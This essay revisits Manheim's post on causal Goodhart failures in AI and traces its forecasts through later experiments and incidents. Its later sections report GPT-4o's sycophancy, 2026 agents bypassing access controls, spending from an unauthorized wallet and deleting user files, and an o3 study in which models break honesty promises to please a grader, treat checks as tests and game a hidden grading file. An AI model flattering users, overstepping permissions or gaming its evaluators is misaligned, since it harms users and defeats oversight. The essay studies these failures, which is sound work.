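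An oracle can answer honestly and still give harmful advice. If someone asks it how to increase next year's harvest, and its model leaves out insects, it will recommend killing the sparrows and predict a gain of 10. If people follow the advice, the harvest will fall by 30, just as it would have if the AI had acted alone. Manheim makes a similar point about human feedback, saying that people who judge an AI's projected outcomes are also unaware of the perverse effect. The same applies to people who read an oracle's answers.

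An oracle does give people a chance to stop, since they choose which methods to consider and can ask a biologist first. That is an advantage over an AI that acts directly, but it only helps if someone knows about the insects and the people in charge listen.

### What readers proposed

Most of the discussion under the post was about whether an AI could handle the problem itself. One commenter thought existing research programmes already covered it implicitly. An AI that understood causal Goodhart would allow for the risk and act conservatively when the risk was high. The commenter expected this behaviour to follow from a good decision theory, which MIRI was working on, and thought the large-scale human deliberation in Paul Christiano's approach would consider the risk too. Manheim disagreed, though he said he hadn't followed MIRI's work closely and didn't know Christiano's approach well. He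 thought that identifying causes while interfering with the system as little as possible was a further hard problem, and he didn't think it was on anyone's agenda. The commenter was "pretty sure" that identifying causality was a major goal of MIRI's work.

He also conceded that an AI might avoid the problem by recognizing where it doesn't understand causality and being "extra careful there". This matters because the post argues that caution helps much less with causal mistakes. But extra care would not help an AI that was confident in a wrong model, as the sparrow planners were.

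Another reader asked what would count as actual causal Goodhart, and whether it happens only when the AI's model is worse than people's. Manheim replied with an example in which someone who wants a drink asks an AI for a cup of H2O. The AI knows that water has an ordinary and a heavy form, and decides to supply equal amounts of each. The person doesn't know the difference, and the effects take months to show, so human feedback might not catch the mistake.

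A single glass of heavy water would do no harm. Heavy water is toxic only when it replaces a large share of the body's water, so the AI would have to keep serving it. The example shows that a better causal model isn't enough to keep people safe, but it is a doubtful case of causal Goodhart. The AI may know exactly what heavy water does, and the failure is that the request left out what the person cared about.

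A third reader suggested three remedies:

- **A penalty on changes to causal structure.** The AI would compare its predictions of the causal structure before and after an action and keep the difference small, even if both predictions were wrong. Manheim wasn't sure he understood this. He didn't see how it would cope with the huge number of plausible structures.
- **Human causal models.** People would give the AI their own account of what causes what along with the metric, and the AI would check whether its plan violated their assumptions.
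- **Causal transparency.** The AI would explain how its plan will affect the proxy. If the goal is happiness, the proxy is the score on an online questionnaire and the plan is to hack the questionnaire, people can see the problem without knowing how the hack works.

Manheim objected that human causal models and causal transparency both require people to understand the domain, and too often they don't. He wrote that these remedies would still fail if causal understanding grows more slowly than capability. The questionnaire example is a partial counterexample, because anyone can see that the plan bypasses happiness, so transparency should work well against metric manipulation. It would do little against the sparrow mistake, where the explanation (sparrows eat grain, so fewer sparrows means more grain) sounds sensible.

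### Experiments and formal work

Hal Ashton built a small test of metric manipulation in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A dog in Scotland has to decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. High air pressure brings sunshine 90% of the time, and a barometer in the house reads the pressure correctly 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that sets the reading to high without changing the weather. The dog earns 8 points for a sunny walk without a coat and 4 for a rainy walk with one, and loses 8 if it chooses wrongly. It also loses 1 point for waiting or pressing the button.

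Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. When the dog couldn't see the true pressure, DQN learned in every run to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, while A2C learned in every run to wait for a genuine high reading. A2C's average reward was 4.15, against 2.05 for DQN, although DQN had trained on five times as many episodes. DQN also pressed the button in every run of a second experiment, in which the pressure tended to persist from one period to the next.

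Ashton suggests that DQN fails because it learns from a store of past experience that doesn't record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so genuine and faked high readings look the same. A2C learns only from its current strategy, which may be why it avoids this mistake. Ashton deliberately made the problem awkward, and says that adding past actions to what the dog observes might solve it. The experiment shows that ordinary algorithms can make this mistake and the choice of algorithm can matter more than the amount of training.

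Formal work on the causal variant is at an early stage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating the cases but notes that they did not fully formalize the problem. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that a system can end up with a proxy that diverges from the goal if it learns without accounting for the causal structure behind its data. They distinguish a shared cause from two other structures, which they call "mirror confounding" and "cascading".

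*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes testing whether raising a proxy will keep raising the goal. People often check whether the two are correlated, but correlation doesn't show this. The talk's model is the Watt governor, a device that adjusts the supply of steam to an engine to match demand. By analogy, optimizing a proxy is useful only while improvements in the proxy match improvements in the goal. In the example of the two test scores, the correlation starts at 0.8 whatever the teacher plans to do. Raising everyone's skill by one unit raises both scores by one, but adding a point to everyone's M in the grade book leaves G unchanged.

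## How was the post received, and has its forecast held?

Few people discussed the post outside its comment thread. Manheim entered it, along with the joint paper, in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, which Mowshowitz and colleagues were running when the post appeared. He had hoped to finish a further paper, on the adversarial case, in time, and entered these two because he hadn't. The organizers received 37 entries and split $15,000 among five winners. Manheim did not win, but Garrabrant, his co-author, took second prize for other posts.

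GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists only six links to *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, four of them from Manheim himself. Researchers have cited the joint paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, much more widely. Gao and colleagues used its categories to interpret their over-optimization experiments, and Fermat's Library has published an annotated edition of it.

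Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, applied the taxonomy to known AI safety problems. They compared what designers want, the objective they write down, and the objective that the system's behaviour reveals. They class a gap between the first two as regressional or extremal. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI went in circles hitting the same reward blocks instead of following the track, which they call an extremal failure through a change of regime. They class an AI that breaks a vase because its objective ignores vases as an extremal failure through model insufficiency.

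Krakovna and Kumar use the causal variant only for tampering. In a test game called Rocks & Diamonds, an AI is supposed to deliver diamonds, but it can change its reward function so that rocks count too. Its reward then goes up without more diamonds being delivered. This corresponds to metric manipulation, like the nurse cooling the thermometer. The sparrow campaign doesn't clearly fit this category, because the planners damaged the goal itself through a link they had left out. Krakovna and Kumar also list impact measures as a remedy for extremal failures but not for tampering, which fits Manheim's doubts in Conclusion 6.

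### Manheim's sequels

Manheim returned to the adversarial case in September 2018 with *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*. He had delayed the post because he wasn't sure he was on the right track, and he asked readers for feedback. It lists five ways in which several agents can fail, and Manheim gave them definitions and toy models in the paper that followed:

- Accidental steering: agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an unremarkable biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
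- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Scientists who all want good research spend their time competing for the same grants.
- Adversarial optimization: one agent exploits the gaps in another's model, as a chess program does when it picks the openings its opponent plays worst.
- Input spoofing and filtering: one agent gives another false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence from it.
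- Goal co-option: an attacker directly changes another agent's objective, data or output.

One of the toy models for accidental steering has a threshold that no single agent can see. Suppose three fishing fleets each get a benefit of 10 plus the total catch, as long as the total is at most 10. Above that, the fish population collapses and the benefit is 10 minus the total. If each fleet catches 3, each gets 19. If one fleet tries 4, the total reaches 10 and the benefit rises to 20, so the trial looks like a success. If all three then catch 4, the benefit falls to −2.

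In his December 2019 comment on *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim wrote that all failures of this kind "are actually single agent failure modes" that result from misaligned goals or poor coordination. The fleets fit this description, since each suffers an ordinary change of regime caused by the others' fishing. Manheim also admitted that the paper had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped.

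The remedies differ even if the mechanisms are the same. Satisficing can keep an agent from over-optimizing by accident, but Manheim does not consider it an effective defence against other agents that exploit it.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) considers what an organization can do about people who game its metrics. It can keep a metric secret, but people gradually work out what earns rewards, and secrecy reduces trust. It can randomize the weights on several measures, which makes gaming less worthwhile but ties rewards less closely to the goal. It can add more measures, though testing more school subjects won't help if students cheat on every test. It can also choose part of the metric after everyone has acted, which lets it ignore or punish attempts at gaming, but people get feedback late and may suspect unfairness. A journal version, *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim,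 2023), covers the same four strategies.

### Why causal failures should wait for deployment

Conclusion 5 is the post's forecast, that causal mistakes will appear "as proto-AI systems are fully deployed" and not in limited tests.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to choose among three approved doses of a drug. The AI has little room to make a causal mistake, because doctors drew up the list using their knowledge of causes. If the hospital also lets the AI control staffing, purchasing and admissions, the AI can take actions whose effects nobody has worked through. Testing it in a simulated hospital may not help, because a simulation contains only the causal links its designers thought to include.

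Manheim mentioned one possible counterexample, which he had heard second-hand, from OpenAI's early work on what became World of Bits, a platform where AI systems learn to use websites. Giving a reinforcement learning system a web browser and a mouse had caused "weird problems", including, if he remembered correctly, crashing the entire system. This happened during development, so it counts against the forecast's timing. But it supports his reason for the forecast, because the developers had given the system a wide range of actions in a complicated environment. The story is too vague to show whether the problems were causal mistakes.

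OpenAI researchers have since agreed with the general point about testing. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably arise only when models are exposed to the full range of real use. But that claim covers failures of every kind, and Manheim's forecast was specifically about causal ones.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in detail.

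OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to go ahead and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, and on Monday it began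 restoring the previous version.

Regressional Goodhart explains part of this. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, so a developer who selects for high ratings also selects for agreement. But if the error in the ratings had been light-tailed and independent of helpfulness, the average answer would still have become more helpful, whereas this update made the model worse.

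Extremal Goodhart explains that better. While the main reward signal limited flattery, a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. Once the update weakened that limit, training could make the model more agreeable than it had been when the ratings were a fair guide to helpfulness. This is an inference from OpenAI's account, which doesn't include data on how the relationship between ratings and helpfulness changed.

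The causal variant may also apply, since flattery can raise a rating without making the answer more helpful, as in metric manipulation. A chatbot that keeps validating someone might also change what that person wants to hear, and so change what their ratings mean. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gives this idea some support. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But OpenAI gives no evidence that users had changed in this way, and the update was available for only a few days.

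The update is therefore most likely an extremal failure. It matches the timing in Conclusion 5, but not the kind of mistake Manheim predicted. It is a better example for Conclusion 2, his advice to check results against something outside the system. The A/B test was a weak outside check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training. The expert testers were more independent, and some noticed a problem. OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call" and committed to blocking releases on the basis of such judgements, even when the metrics look good.

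### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI began disclosing cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, had misbehaved. Its framework covers models that act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had disclosed 19 incidents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and the company took months to notice them or make them public.

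Most of the cases Forlini describes are overreach, in which a model finishes a task by doing something it has no permission to do. One model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether they should do this, then went ahead.

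In both cases, the models seem to have understood what their actions would do, and the actions worked, so neither case looks like a causal mistake. The sparrow campaign was one, because its planners were wrong about what killing the birds would do.

The more likely problem is the proxy. OpenAI had another AI model grade the hospital data task, and it marked some of the responses correct. Rewarding such responses in training makes the behaviour more likely. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award, has suggested a similar explanation for a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training.

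A better candidate for a causal mistake comes from ordinary use. Several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorization, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. This was a causal mistake if the model failed to predict what its commands would delete, or overreach again if it predicted the deletions but wrongly treated them as authorized. The summary attributes the harm to how the model interpreted instructions and permissions, which makes overreach more likely.

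OpenAI's disclosures are a poor place to look for causal mistakes, however, because the company collects cases where a model did something its developers had not authorized and would not have wanted. If an agent did exactly what people asked and caused harm through a link nobody knew about, that might not count as misalignment, and Manheim expected such harm to become obvious only after a long delay. The independent evaluator METR warns of a related gap in its own collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The collection relies mostly on public reports, so METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

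At least some of the disclosed incidents happened during testing, which seems to contradict Conclusion 5. But these models could reach the live internet, so the tests were not the limited cases Manheim had in mind. As in the World of Bits story, problems appeared once a system had many possible actions in a complicated environment, whether or not anyone had released it. OpenAI has since blocked access to the live internet during training and evaluation.

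### Is there still no adversary?

In Manheim's post, the AI is the regulator and optimizes a metric that people gave it. Reinforcement learning adds another regulator, the training process, which favours whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. A model that understands this can behave like an employee who knows how the boss measures performance, and this behaviour is one of Manheim's two forms of adversarial Goodhart.

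In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents that described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while for the others these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave the copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

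| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, including whether the models used double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied between evaluations. The tested versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how strongly the released o3 would favour a grader.

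Whether such a model is an adversary depends on why it wants the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which want approval for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which use it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. An instrumental reward-seeker is clearly an adversary as Krakovna and Kumar use the term, meaning an agent that exploits the proxy to pursue a different goal. A terminal reward-seeker has no goal beyond the proxy, so it is closer to the AI in Manheim's post, except that it may know that its developers want something else.

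The experiment can't distinguish between these two motives, because a model with either one would change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. The assumption that there is no adversary still fits the GPT-4o update, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the model was deliberately exploiting the ratings. The assumption is much less safe for a model that has learned to reason about its grader.

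Reward-seeking also weakens Manheim's advice to check results externally. A model that recognizes a check can behave well while the check lasts. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and submitted the code the user would have wanted. Developers could try to hide their checks, as Manheim suggests organizations do with metrics, but models may find them. In another example, a model added unrelated text-processing code to its answer because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for it.
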